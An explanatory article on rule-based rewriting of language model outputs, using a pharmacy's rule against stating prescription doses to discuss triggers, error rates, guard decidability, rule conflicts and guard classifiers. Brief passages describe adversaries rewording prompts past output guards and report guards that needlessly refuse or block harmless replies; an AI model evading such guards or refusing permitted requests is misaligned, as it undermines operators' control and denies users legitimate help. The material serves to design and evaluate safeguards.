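# Rule-based rewriting of language model outputs: conditional rules, classifier triggers and how they fail

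## What a rewriting rule is and where it acts

Rule-based rewriting controls what users see from a language model without changing the model itself. Software between the model and the user examines each reply and changes those that meet some condition. An *output rule* is that condition together with the action that changes the reply. The *trigger* is the part that tests whether the condition holds, and it can be as simple as a list of words or as complex as a second language model. A trigger's *category* is the kind of content it is meant to detect.

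Several products have such rules built in. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, an open-source toolkit, has "output rails" that either reject a model's output or alter it, for instance by removing sensitive data. In Google Cloud's *Guardrails*, a developer picks a trigger (a list of phrases, a text-matching pattern, a plain-language instruction, or code) and an "outcome", which can be a fixed message, a handoff to another agent, or a newly generated response.

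Suppose a pharmacy runs an assistant on its website. The pharmacy does not want the assistant giving out doses of prescription drugs, because the right dose depends on the customer's age, kidneys and other medicines, and the prescriber has already settled it. So the pharmacy adopts one rule: if a reply states a specific dose of a prescription drug, replace the dose with advice to follow the label or ask the pharmacist. A customer asks whether to take amoxicillin, an antibiotic, with food. The model drafts this:

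> You can take amoxicillin with or without food. The usual adult dose is 500 mg three times a day, ideally evenly spaced.

The rule fires, and the customer reads this instead:

> You can take amoxicillin with or without food. The dose to take is on the label of your medicine, or you can ask the pharmacist. It's best to space the doses evenly.

The rewrite keeps the answer to the customer's question and the advice about spacing, both of which a flat refusal would have removed. The draft contained no mistake, since 500 mg three times a day is an ordinary adult dose. The rule still changes it because the pharmacy objects to this category of content, even when it is accurate.

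### The rule as a formula

Write *q* for the customer's query and *y* for the model's reply. The trigger gives the pair a score *s*(*q*, *y*), usually between 0 and 1, which is higher the more strongly the reply appears to belong to the category. The operator chooses a *threshold* τ. If *A*(*q*, *y*) is the changed reply, the user receives

$$D(q,y)=\begin{cases}A(q,y) & \text{if } s(q,y)\ge\tau\\[2pt] y & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

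The score takes the query into account because a reply's meaning can depend on it. For example, "Yes, two of those, morning and evening" gives a dose if the question was about tablets, but not if it was about eye-drop appointments.

A word list or matching pattern can only produce a score of 0 or 1. A *guard model*, a language model trained or prompted to classify messages under a policy, can also produce scores in between. The platform in *OpenGuardrails* (2025) takes the probability that its guard model assigns to "unsafe" rather than "safe" as the first word of its verdict, and compares it with a configurable threshold τ.

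The action *A* can be almost anything. In early chatbots that paired a classifier with a canned reply, *A* returned the same sentence every time. The university policy assistant in *Carolina Guide* (2026) automatically corrects minor violations in a draft and rejects drafts with major ones. A rule can also act on the user's message before the model answers. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a safety filter for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt when the unsafe score reaches 0.43, sends it for review when the classifier's uncertainty reaches 0.45, and otherwise lets it through.

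*PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published match to the pharmacy's arrangement. Its system delivers a reply if its assessor finds the reply safe. Otherwise a *rewriter*, the model that produces the changed text, receives the reply and descriptions of the policies it seems to break, and the assessor judges the new version. If the text still fails after a set number of attempts, the user gets a fixed refusal. The formula above describes one pass of this loop. The system checks each new version because a changed reply may still score τ or higher. For example, a rewriter told to take the dose out of the amoxicillin answer might well produce "one capsule three times a day", which still states a dose.

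### How a model produces text, and where an operator can intervene

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or a piece of a word. It first turns the prompt into lists of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these lists, one layer after another, using the model's *weights*, the numbers set by training. The intermediate results are the model's *activations*. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The complete reply can be inspected only after the model has written the final token.

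A *classifier* is a program that sorts its input into categories, usually with a score for each. In Microsoft's documentation for its hosted models, the sample responses include separate classifier verdicts for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence alongside the text. The *system prompt* is the operator's standing instructions, placed before the conversation. In Microsoft's samples, it is "You are a helpful assistant." *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes a model's weights so that it behaves differently.

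An operator who wants to keep doses out of replies can act in any of five places.

| Place | What the operator changes | Access the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The weights | The weights themselves, or a vendor's fine-tuning service |
| Prompt | The text that the model receives | Permission to write the system prompt |
| Activations | The intermediate numbers during generation | A copy of the model running under the operator's control |
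| Next token | The scores from which the model picks each token | A vendor's setting, or a copy of the model |
| Finished text | The reply | The reply, before the user sees it |

Published lists of these places tend to leave out edits to a finished reply. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) sorts control methods into input, structural, state and output, but "output" there means the choice of tokens during generation. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) lists five points of intervention: weights, decoding (the choice of tokens), prompt, token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the prompt) and activations. Both papers list ways to steer a model, and an output rule does not change the model.

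A pharmacy that rents its model from a vendor has limited access to it, which rules out many options. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new users on May 7, 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. The pharmacy could still fine-tune a model with public weights or look for another vendor.

Developers also have only partial control over the next token. The logit_bias setting, described in Microsoft's reference for its hosted OpenAI models, adds a number between −100 and 100 to a chosen token's score before the model picks. A value of −100 should ban the token. The pharmacy could ban the token for "mg", but the model could then write "half a gram" or "two capsules", and it could no longer tell a customer which tablet strengths the shop has in stock. The setting is also often unavailable. In mid-2025 Microsoft listed logit_bias among the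 parameters that its reasoning models (models that work through a problem in hidden text before answering) did not support, and according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference, support for parameters varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. The GPT-5 series does offer a narrower control, which lets a developer supply a grammar that the text of a tool call has to match.

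Writing an instruction into the system prompt is easy and nearly always possible. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please policy enforcement", because nothing guarantees that the model will comply.

An output rule needs the least access of all, only the text and a position between the model and the user. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that filtering from outside is the best an operator can do with black-box access, but an external filter cannot detect what happens inside the model, and each filter requires a separate run of a guard model. The output check in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) is the last enforcement point before the user, so it can block a reply that breaks policy even when an attacker has already influenced the agent. Ansari (2026) similarly finds in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning removes safeguards built into a model, while controls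 on the surrounding platform can persist. Operators can also combine safeguards at several points, as developers now do across training, deployment and later monitoring, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025).

Conditional activation steering, which Lee and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, is an if-then rule that works inside the model. They extract a condition vector **c** from contrasting sets of prompts. This vector is a direction in the activations that marks a kind of request, such as a harmful one. They also extract a behaviour vector **v**, which pushes the model towards refusing, from contrasting refusals and compliant openings. During generation an activation **h** becomes **h** + *f*·α·**v**, where α sets the strength of the push and *f* switches from 0 to 1 when the similarity between **h** and its projection onto **c** crosses a threshold.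 On Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion weights, this raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 1.0% to 2.4%. Like an output rule, the method has a score, a threshold and an action, but the score measures the model's internal state, in these experiments while it processes the prompt, and the action makes some continuations likelier without editing particular words. Steering might make the pharmacy's model write about doses less often, but it could not replace one sentence and keep the two around it. It also does not remove a behaviour completely. When Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, applied the method to Gemma-3 4B, toxic continuations fell from 6.52% to 3.70%, and to 2.14% when they steered only selected components of the activations. It is also unclear whether steering works better than prompting. Lee and colleagues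 found it better at confining a model to one subject, in most of the categories they tried, whereas *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes activation steering methods as still struggling to outperform prompting.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

Since the trigger decides which replies change, an operator needs a way to count its errors. In an invented example, pharmacists read 1,000 of the assistant's replies and find 50 that state a specific dose of a prescription drug. The trigger flags 60 of the same 1,000 replies. For this or any other rule, comparing the trigger's flags with the reviewers' labels sorts the replies into four groups: correctly flagged, wrongly flagged, missed, and correctly left alone.

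| | Reply states a specific dose | Reply does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger flags it** | Correct flag: 45 replies, such as "The usual adult dose is 500 mg three times a day" | *False positive*: 15 replies, such as "We stock atorvastatin in 10 mg and 20 mg tablets" |
| **Trigger does not flag it** | *Miss*: 5 replies, such as "Take one with breakfast and one at bedtime" | Correct pass: 935 replies, such as "We close at six on Saturdays" |

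A *false positive* is a permitted reply that the trigger flags, so the system changes it needlessly. A *miss* is a rule-breaking reply that reaches the customer unflagged. *Precision* is the share of flagged replies that broke the rule, here 45 out of 60, or 75%. *Recall* is the share of rule-breaking replies that the trigger flagged, here 45 out of 50, or 90%.

Neither number is very useful alone. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a theoretical treatment of filters that block or pass outputs, defines a guard as "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output (no misses, in the table's terms) and "permissive" if it passes every permitted one (no false positives). Either property is trivial to achieve alone, by blocking everything or passing everything, but achieving both at once is difficult.

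*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tests a guard that checks an answer sentence by sentence as it appears. At a threshold chosen for early interception, the guard interrupts 95.0% of harmful answers and 28.5% of benign ones. A stricter threshold would interrupt fewer benign answers but miss more harmful ones. If the pharmacy's trigger had those rates of 95.0% and 28.5%, it would catch 47 or 48 of the 50 replies with doses and needlessly rewrite about 271 of the other 950. Its recall would be 95%, but its precision would be only about 15%.

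### Three ways to fail

An output rule can fail because its condition is badly stated, its trigger makes mistakes, or its change to the text does harm. Precision and recall measure only the trigger's mistakes.

They take the condition for granted, as does *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, which treats the set of forbidden outputs as given and does not address how to specify it. For the pharmacy, it is not obvious whether "no more than eight tablets in 24 hours" is a specific dose, or whether the rule should cover a reply that only repeats the dose a customer typed in. If the wording leaves this open, two pharmacists will fill in the table differently, and a trigger that follows the wording perfectly may still change the wrong replies. A list of forbidden words avoids the problem, and *From Alignment to Access Control* uses one as its example of a definition concrete enough for deterministic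 enforcement, but the pharmacy's condition, "states a specific dose", is not a list of words.

A rewrite can cause harm even when the condition is clear and the trigger is right. Methotrexate, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, is dangerous when patients take it daily instead of weekly. Suppose the model drafts "Take your 10 mg of methotrexate once a week, never every day." The trigger flags the reply because it states a dose, and the rewriter replaces the whole sentence with advice to follow the label. The customer never sees the warning against daily use, and the case appears in the table as a correct flag.

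## Writing rules that a machine can apply

A machine can apply some policies without interpreting anything, while others need judgement at every step. *From Alignment to Access Control* describes this difference with two scales, one for how a policy is defined (strict to fuzzy) and one for how it is enforced (hard to soft). Hard enforcement is deterministic, so the same text always gets the same treatment. Soft enforcement relies on a machine-learning model, and nobody can guarantee the result.

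The paper pairs a strictly defined rule, "Remove SSN and names", with a text-matching pattern, which is hard enforcement. It pairs a fuzzier rule, "Prevent hateful speech", with a trained classifier, which is soft enforcement. Both pairings are reasonable, but an operator who enforces a strict rule softly gives up a guarantee that hard enforcement could have provided.

A rule about "names" may not belong at the strict end. A pattern can match a US Social Security number because it always has nine digits. A pattern can also enforce "remove these names" if a list of forty employees follows. Without the list, software has to work out whether "Rose", "Will" and "May" are people in each sentence.

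The pharmacy's rule is partly strict and partly fuzzy. "Prescription drug" can be strict, because the pharmacy's catalogue marks which products need a prescription. The drug's name alone would not be enough, because American pharmacies sell 200 mg ibuprofen tablets off the shelf and dispense 800 mg tablets on prescription. "States a specific dose" is fuzzy, because it doesn't settle whether a daily maximum or a figure the customer gave counts.

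### From one sentence to a definition

The pharmacy can't make the whole rule strict, but it can settle many of the doubtful cases in advance, so that neither a reviewer nor a classifier has to guess. A usable definition might read:

> A reply states a specific dose if it tells the customer how much of a prescription medicine to take, at one time or over a period. The amount can be a weight, a volume, a number of tablets or other units, or a share of an earlier amount. A prescription medicine is any product our catalogue marks as prescription-only. As an exception, a reply may repeat an amount the customer has already given, but it may not tell the customer that this amount is right or safe.

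The definition needs examples, and the most useful ones lie close to the boundary.

| Reply | Specific dose? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The usual adult dose is 500 mg three times a day." | Yes | Gives an amount to take |
| "Take one with breakfast and one at bedtime." | Yes | Tablets count as an amount |
| "Take half of what you took yesterday." | Yes | A share of an earlier amount |
| "No more than eight tablets in 24 hours." | Yes | An amount over a period |
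| "We stock atorvastatin in 10 mg and 20 mg tablets." | No | Describes the stock |
| "Take methotrexate once a week, never every day." | No | Says how often, not how much |
| "Yes, you can take your 20 mg of atorvastatin in the evening." | No, if the customer gave the figure | Falls under the exception |
| "Yes, 20 mg is the right dose for you." | Yes | Confirms the customer's figure |

Another pharmacy could write each line differently. Leaving out frequency keeps the warning against daily methotrexate, but it also lets through "take it three times a day" when the prescriber may have said twice. The limit on the exception covers "right or safe" but not "dangerous", because a customer who writes that they have taken 10 mg of methotrexate every day this week needs to be told that this is an emergency. Replacing that reply with advice to follow the label could do serious harm.

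Small changes in a rule's wording can change whether an action breaks it. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that tries to use a tool and fails. The agent has broken a rule against attempting the operation, but not a rule against completing it. They trained guard models on cases that show such differences. Some cases kept the record of what the agent did and changed a permission, a threshold or an exception in the policy, while others kept the policy and changed a fact, such as whether the agent had authorisation. Their model with 4 billion weights reached 89.3% accuracy on their own test set but 71.8% on DynaBench, an outside benchmark of user-written rules, so the skill carried over only in part. The pharmacy can use the same method to write its examples. The two replies about 20 mg of atorvastatin differ mainly in whether the assistant endorses the figure,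 and if two reviewers disagree about them, the definition has a gap.

The definition also breaks the original question, "does this reply state a specific dose?", into four narrower ones. Does the reply give an amount to take? Is the product prescription-only? Did the customer give the amount first? Does the reply call that amount right or safe? A catalogue lookup can answer the second question once software has identified the product the reply refers to. The other three still need a classifier or a judging model.

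### When exact enforcement is possible

A theorem in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* identifies which policies software could, in principle, enforce without errors. In the theorem, a policy is a set *B* of forbidden text strings. A guard is a program that takes a prompt and an output, always finishes, and either blocks or passes the output. An *exact* guard has no misses (it is sound) and no false positives (it is permissive). A policy is *decidable* if some algorithm always finishes and correctly reports, for every string, whether it is in *B*.

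The theorem assumes that the model can produce every finite string, given the right prompt and random choices. Under that assumption, **an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable**.

One half of the proof is immediate. If an algorithm decides *B*, the operator can use that algorithm as the guard.

For the other half, suppose we have an exact guard and want to use it to decide whether a string *w* is forbidden. The guard takes a prompt and a string, and its verdict is reliable only if the model can produce that string from that prompt. So we run the model on all pairs of prompts and random seeds, in a fixed order, until it produces *w*. The search must end because the model can produce every string. We then give the guard *w* and the prompt that produced it, and its verdict is the answer. This works for every *w*, so the procedure decides *B*.

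If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many strings. If a guard made only finitely many errors, a list of corrections could fix them all, and the corrected guard would decide *B*, which is impossible. A guard with no misses must therefore block infinitely many permitted strings.

Some easily stated policies are undecidable, such as "never output a program that would delete the user's files if run". A program might run a long calculation and then delete the files. It deletes them only if the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every calculation, whether it ends. "Never output a false statement of arithmetic" is also undecidable, by a theorem of Kurt Gödel.

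Output rules may still work well, because the theorem is about the number of strings and gives no lower bound on the average error. For any probability distribution over outputs and any small positive number δ, some finite set of strings has a total probability above 1 − δ. A guard that stores the right verdict for each of those strings and blocks everything else never lets through a forbidden output, and it blocks a permitted one with probability below δ. Such a guard exists even for an undecidable policy, although no general procedure can build it.

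The theorem also stops applying once outputs have a maximum length, because there are then finitely many of them and a lookup table could in principle store every verdict. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>5000</sup> different 1,000-token replies, so the table would be far too large to build. A much shorter program might give the same verdicts, but the theorem doesn't establish whether one exists.

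Rules about surface form are easier still. A program can check a reply against a list of banned phrases without error, taking one step per character. It can also use a little context, for example by flagging a word unless a certain other word comes right after it.

The pharmacy's assistant has a length limit, so nothing here rules out an exact guard for the dose rule. In practice, though, nobody can write down the full set of replies that state a dose, and pharmacists would disagree about whether some replies belong in it. The pharmacy could instead define a reply that states a dose as any reply that a particular guard model flags. Enforcement would then be exact by definition, but the rule would include all of the guard model's mistakes.

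For policies about meaning or effect, the paper recommends stating a tolerated error rate and the kinds of use and adversary it assumes. The adversary matters because a low average error rate offers little protection against someone who rewords a question until a forbidden reply gets through. If adversaries account for a share α of uses, succeed with probability σ, and cause harm of at least λ with each success, the expected harm per use is at least ασλ, however well the guard performs on ordinary traffic.

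Limited computing time also restricts what a prompt filter can detect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some language models no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

### Rules with exceptions

Operators usually use more than one rule. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models apply whole policies. It includes 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, on subjects such as privacy, fraud and specialised advice. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, for a total of 3,000 policies and 61,699 distinct rules. The model under test reads a conversation and a policy, and must name every rule the chatbot broke and no others.

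At the lowest level, a policy has about 16 rules, and each can be judged alone. The middle level adds *exception rules*, which waive another rule in certain circumstances and usually replace it with a different duty, and *conditional rules*, which make another rule stricter. The top level rewrites all these rules in the terms of an invented regulatory framework, so that a model has to learn new definitions from the policy itself.

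Exceptions and conditions can change which rules a conversation breaks. In one example, a user with a smart-home start-up wants to store customers' voice recordings without asking for consent each time, and the chatbot helps while repeatedly advising legal review. Under the basic policy, the chatbot breaks six rules. The middle level keeps those rules and adds 13 more, which removes three of the six violations and creates four new ones. For instance, the basic policy forbids code samples without advice to consult a professional, and the chatbot gave that advice. At the middle level, if the user mentions a tight deadline, a conditional rule also requires the chatbot to warn of legal penalties for deploying the code without consent. The chatbot gave no such warning, so the same reply now counts as a violation.

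OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had the best overall score in June 2026, named exactly the right set of rules in 54.0% of cases at the lowest level, 35.3% at the middle one and 12.9% at the top. (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better on this measure at the lowest and top levels, with 58.1% and 13.7%.)

An exact match is a harsh standard when a typical case has about six broken rules. Zhang and colleagues also counted individual errors. At the lowest level, GPT-5.5 wrongly included or left out 10.3% of the rules listed by either the model or the answer key. Errors in the answer key may explain some of the shortfall, since language models wrote and labelled the cases, and experts agreed with a little over 90% of the sample they reviewed. There is also no human score for comparison. Still, an operator who puts thirty interlocking rules into a guard model's prompt should not expect it to apply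 all of them correctly.

The researchers also tried asking about one rule at a time, with its exceptions and conditions already gathered next to it. The table shows the share of exact matches for GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, an open-weight OpenAI guard model that takes a written policy.

| | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
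| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The guard model's rise from 2.0% to 42.3% suggests that it could interpret most of the rules but could not identify which ones modified others. GPT-5.5 also gained at the middle level but lost a little where the rules were independent. Part of the gain comes from gathering the rules, which someone had to do beforehand. This is a reason for the pharmacy to put the exception about the customer's own figure in the dose rule rather than forty lines further down. Judging rules separately, however, requires a model call for each rule, and every added rule brings its own false positives.

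At the lowest level, many errors came from matching words without checking what they meant in the sentence. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had denied it or attributed it to someone else. The pharmacy should therefore include an example such as "I can't tell you whether 500 mg is right for you", which contains an amount but doesn't tell anyone to take it. At the middle level, most models' errors came mainly from exceptions. A common mistake was to apply an exception because a single phrase resembled its condition.

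### When rules edit the same text

The benchmark requires only verdicts. Output rules also change the reply, so applying one rule can make another rule's condition true or false.

Suppose the pharmacy adds two rules. One appends "I am not a doctor" to any reply about medicines that lacks that sentence. The other deletes sentences in which the assistant talks about itself. If the software keeps applying the rules until neither applies, it will add and delete the disclaimer forever.

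A length limit can also conflict with a rule that adds text, whichever the software applies first. Suppose the software cuts anything beyond 60 words, and every reply about medicines must end with the ten-word warning "Ask the pharmacist before changing how you take your medicine". The draft has 58 words. If the software applies the limit first, the customer gets 68 words. If it adds the warning first, the customer gets a 60-word reply that ends with "Ask the".

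The order of the rules can also matter when every rule is sensible and the process stops. Suppose a customer has not mentioned an amount, and the draft reply says "Take your 10 mg of methotrexate once a week, never every day". As before, the dose rule replaces the whole sentence, including the warning. A safety rule adds "Never take methotrexate every day" to any reply that mentions methotrexate, unless that sentence is already there. If the safety rule runs first, the dose rule leaves the added warning in place. If the dose rule runs first, it removes the word "methotrexate", so the safety rule no longer applies and the customer sees no warning.

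Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied such problems in *term rewriting*, the theory of systems that transform expressions step by step according to rules. The notation *x* → *y* means that applying one rule once turns text *x* into text *y*, and *x* →* *y* means that zero or more rule applications do. A text is in *normal form* if no rule applies to it.

*Termination* means there is no endless chain *x*₀ → *x*₁ → *x*₂ → …, so the process always reaches a normal form. The disclaimer and the deletion rule lack this property.

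*Confluence* means that texts which have gone different ways can always meet again:

$$\text{if } x \to^{*} y \text{ and } x \to^{*} z,\ \text{then there is some } w \text{ with } y \to^{*} w \text{ and } z \to^{*} w.$$

The methotrexate rules terminate but are not confluent, because they lead to two different normal forms. If a set of rules has both properties, every draft has exactly one final version, whatever order the rules run in.

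The usual way to prove that rewriting terminates is to find a quantity that falls with every step and can't fall forever. If every rule only deletes sentences, that quantity can be the number of sentences. For the dose rule alone, it can be the number of doses in the reply, provided the replacement text never contains one. A rule that appends text breaks a proof based on length, so the operator has to look for another quantity.

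Checking confluence directly would mean examining every possible sequence of edits. Newman's lemma, from 1942, shows that for rules that terminate, it is enough to check that whenever two single edits to the same text give different results, further edits by the rules can turn both results into the same text. In practice, the operator goes through each pair of rules that can apply to the same reply and asks whether one rule's edit could switch the other rule on or off, or alter text that the other rule also edits. Twenty rules make up to 190 such pairs, which is tedious but feasible to check.

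These results assume that a rule does the same thing to the same text every time. When a language model does the rewriting, it may put a dose back in while rephrasing the sentence, so the number of doses is no longer guaranteed to fall. A pharmacy with such a rewriter can use the theory to find clashes between its rules, but not to prove that the rewriting will stop.

### Priorities, caps and explicit logic

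The simplest remedy is to run each rule once, in a fixed order. Twenty rules then take at most twenty steps, and if the rules are deterministic, each draft has a single result. The operator has to choose the order carefully, because a later edit can undo an earlier one. If the software records which rules the original draft triggers before changing anything, the methotrexate warning still applies after an edit removes the drug's name. The software can then make deletions and replacements, shorten what is left to 50 words, and add the ten-word warning at the end.

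A fixed order can't reconcile rules that contradict each other. Customers read "I am not a doctor" only if the rule that adds this disclaimer runs after the rule that deletes it, so somebody at the pharmacy has to decide whether they should see it. According to *From Alignment to Access Control*, designers of access-control systems have long written such decisions down as explicit rules about which policy prevails. Some hospital systems, for example, let an emergency doctor open the chart of another physician's patient, which the normal policy forbids. Many tools for language models instead choose the policy whose wording most closely resembles the user's request, which may not be the most important one.

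A cap on the number of passes guarantees that the process stops, even with an unpredictable rewriter. The software also needs a sensible way to handle replies that reach the cap. If it sends the latest version, the disclaimer will appear after an odd number of edits and be missing after an even number. A *fallback refusal*, such as the fixed message in Bei and colleagues' system, avoids this. Frequent fallbacks on harmless questions may mean that two rules conflict.

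A more ambitious remedy is to state the rules in formal logic and leave only narrow factual questions to a model. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, do this with ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules whose facts have probabilities. The pharmacy's definition would look roughly like this, where ":-" means "if", a comma means "and", and "\+" means "not":

```
new_dose       :- amount_to_take, prescription_only, \+ customer_gave_amount.
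confirmed_dose :- amount_to_take, prescription_only, called_right_or_safe.
```

For each fact on the right, a language model answers "True" or "False". The system rescales the probabilities of these two words to add up to 1. Suppose the probability of "True" is 0.9 for an amount to take, 0.95 for a prescription-only product, 0.2 for the customer having given the amount, and 0.1 for the reply calling it right or safe. The system treats the facts as independent and multiplies their probabilities, so the first rule gets 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 ≈ 0.68 and the second gets 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.1 ≈ 0.09.

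PL-Guard acts on the single rule with the highest probability. Combining the rules could turn many low probabilities into a high one. For example, ten independent rules at 0.1 each give a 65% chance that at least one of them holds. PL-Guard checks the rules against unsafe answers first, and if any exceeds 0.5, it recommends a refusal or a rewrite. Otherwise, it checks whether the draft refused a harmless request, and if so recommends a helpful answer. The model then writes the final reply from that one recommendation, so there is no series of edits that could conflict, although the model may not follow the recommendation.

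Chatterji and colleagues tested this on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The unprotected model gave harmful help on 22.0% of the unsafe prompts. This fell to 6.0% when a language model judged and corrected each draft, and to 0.5% with PL-Guard. PL-Guard also refused or needlessly limited 14.4% of its answers to safe prompts, against 5.2% for the judge, so it looks stricter but not clearly better. Its advantage is that an operator can trace a mistake to its source. In one failure, a user asked how to obtain another person's official record. The model assigned a probability of only 0.06 that the request was harmful, and the rules, applied correctly to this wrong fact, left the draft unchanged. The researchers suggest adding facts about third-party records and authorisation. Increasing the number of facts from 4 to 16 reduced both kinds of error, but increasing it to 24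 made no further difference.

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) checks whether rules that allow or refuse an agent's actions contradict each other, which PL-Guard does not do for its own rules. It describes each action using a fixed set of fields with a limited choice of values, such as whether the data is confidential and whether the recipient is outside the organisation. Two rules conflict if they give opposite decisions on at least one possible action. For example, "refuse to send confidential data outside the organisation" conflicts with "allow messages to auditors", because an auditor may be an outsider and the message may be confidential. A language model proposes new rules as feedback comes in, and a deterministic program rejects any proposal that creates a conflict and returns an action that one rule allows and another refuses.

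Even if a rule passes this check, VEPA activates it only if a cautious upper estimate of its error rate is below a set limit. With a flat prior and a 95% bound, that estimate is still 13% after 20 correct decisions and no wrong ones. When no active rule covers an action, a language model can judge it instead.

The conflict check seems worth having. When Nguyen and colleagues accepted new rules without it, the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 0.13. Removing either of the other two parts they tested lowered the score less.

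The method would need adapting for rules that edit text. VEPA's definition of conflict requires opposite decisions, so it would not cover the length limit and the appended warning, which both call for a change. The pharmacy could still use a fixed set of fields. Its four questions about a reply have 16 possible combinations of answers, and a program can check them all and list those where two rules would edit the same sentence. A person would then choose the order of the rules for each listed combination. As with VEPA, the guarantee would not cover the step of filling in the fields. If the model that does this doesn't recognise "take half of what you took yesterday" as an amount, the dose rule will not apply, whatever order the rules are in.

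## Building the classifier that triggers a rule

The pharmacy's definition of a specific dose covers "half a tablet twice a day", but the trigger still has to identify those words as a dose. Operators mostly choose between four designs for the trigger. A pattern matches particular characters. An embedding search compares the reply with stored examples. A fine-tuned guard model applies categories from its training, and a policy-reading model receives the written rule and the reply.

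### Word lists and patterns

A *regular expression* is a formula that describes a set of strings. The pharmacy might begin with this one, which matches a number followed by a unit:

```
\d+(\.\d+)?\s*(mg|mcg|g|ml)\b
```

`\d+` means one or more digits, the part after it allows decimals, `\s*` allows spaces and `\b` marks the end of a word. The expression runs almost instantly, and anyone can see why it matched. It matches "500 mg three times a day". It misses "half a tablet twice a day", which contains no digits, and even "500 milligrams". It also flags "You wrote that your label says 500 mg three times a day", which the definition permits because the reply only repeats the customer's figure.

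The pharmacy could add "half a tablet" to the expression, but it would also need "a tablet and a half", "one with breakfast" and so on. Each addition also brings false positives. For example, "half a tablet" would match "The score line lets you break off half a tablet", which describes the tablet rather than giving a dose.

A word list can miss most of the replies that a classifier flags as offensive. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) prevented a Facebook chatbot from generating any word on a list of offensive terms. In replies to Reddit conversations, the share containing a listed word fell from 1.7% to 0%, but the share flagged by a separate classifier for offensive language fell only from 10.0% to 9.1%. Since only 1.7% of the original replies contained a listed word, at least 8.3% were flagged without containing one. The classifier makes mistakes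 too, so its figures aren't the true rates of offensive replies.

Fixed lists also stop harmless replies. In late 2024, ChatGPT users found that it stopped with an error message when it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said in December that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again. A few other names caused the same failure, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over false statements about him. The abrupt stops suggest a hard-coded filter on the output, although OpenAI's explanation didn't describe how the tool worked. Such a filter can't distinguish between people who share a name.

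### Similarity to stored examples

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The pharmacy would store embeddings of replies that its pharmacists have labelled "dose" or "no dose". For each new reply, the trigger computes an embedding *u* and compares it with each stored embedding *v*, usually by cosine similarity:

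$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The trigger then uses the label of the nearest examples if they are similar enough.

This design has a good chance of catching "half a tablet twice a day", because the stored examples will include something like "one tablet three times a day". It is less reliable at separating replies on the same subject that differ in one important respect. "Yes, 20 mg is the right dose for you" and "I can't tell you whether 20 mg is the right dose for you" share most of their words, but only the first breaks the rule.

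### Guard models with fixed categories

To build a fine-tuned guard, developers take a language model and train it further on labelled examples until it produces the right verdict. The choice of examples matters a great deal. Xu and colleagues paid people to provoke chatbots into offensive replies, and trained a classifier on the resulting conversations. On new conversations of this kind, the classifier reached an F1 score of 80.8%, while the best one trained without them reached 61.5%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The pharmacy's trigger, with 75% precision and 90% recall, would score about 82%.)

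A guard may perform badly on categories it wasn't trained on. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on more than 100,000 examples. Language models wrote the examples to break or obey rules from over 150 real policy documents, including the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, the GDPR. The table shows each guard's recall.

| Guard | Social media messages | EU AI Act | GDPR |
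|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 36.3% | 53.4% | 60.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Azure Content Safety | 12.7% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| WildGuard | 85.1% | 72.7% | 90.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 81.6% | 79.3% | 87.8% |

Microsoft's Azure Content Safety has categories for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, so it is unlikely to flag a breach of data protection law. The results for Meta's Llama Guard 4 are harder to explain. It caught more than Llama Guard 2 on social media, but almost nothing under the two EU laws. An operator who upgrades a guard therefore needs to test the new version on their own category.

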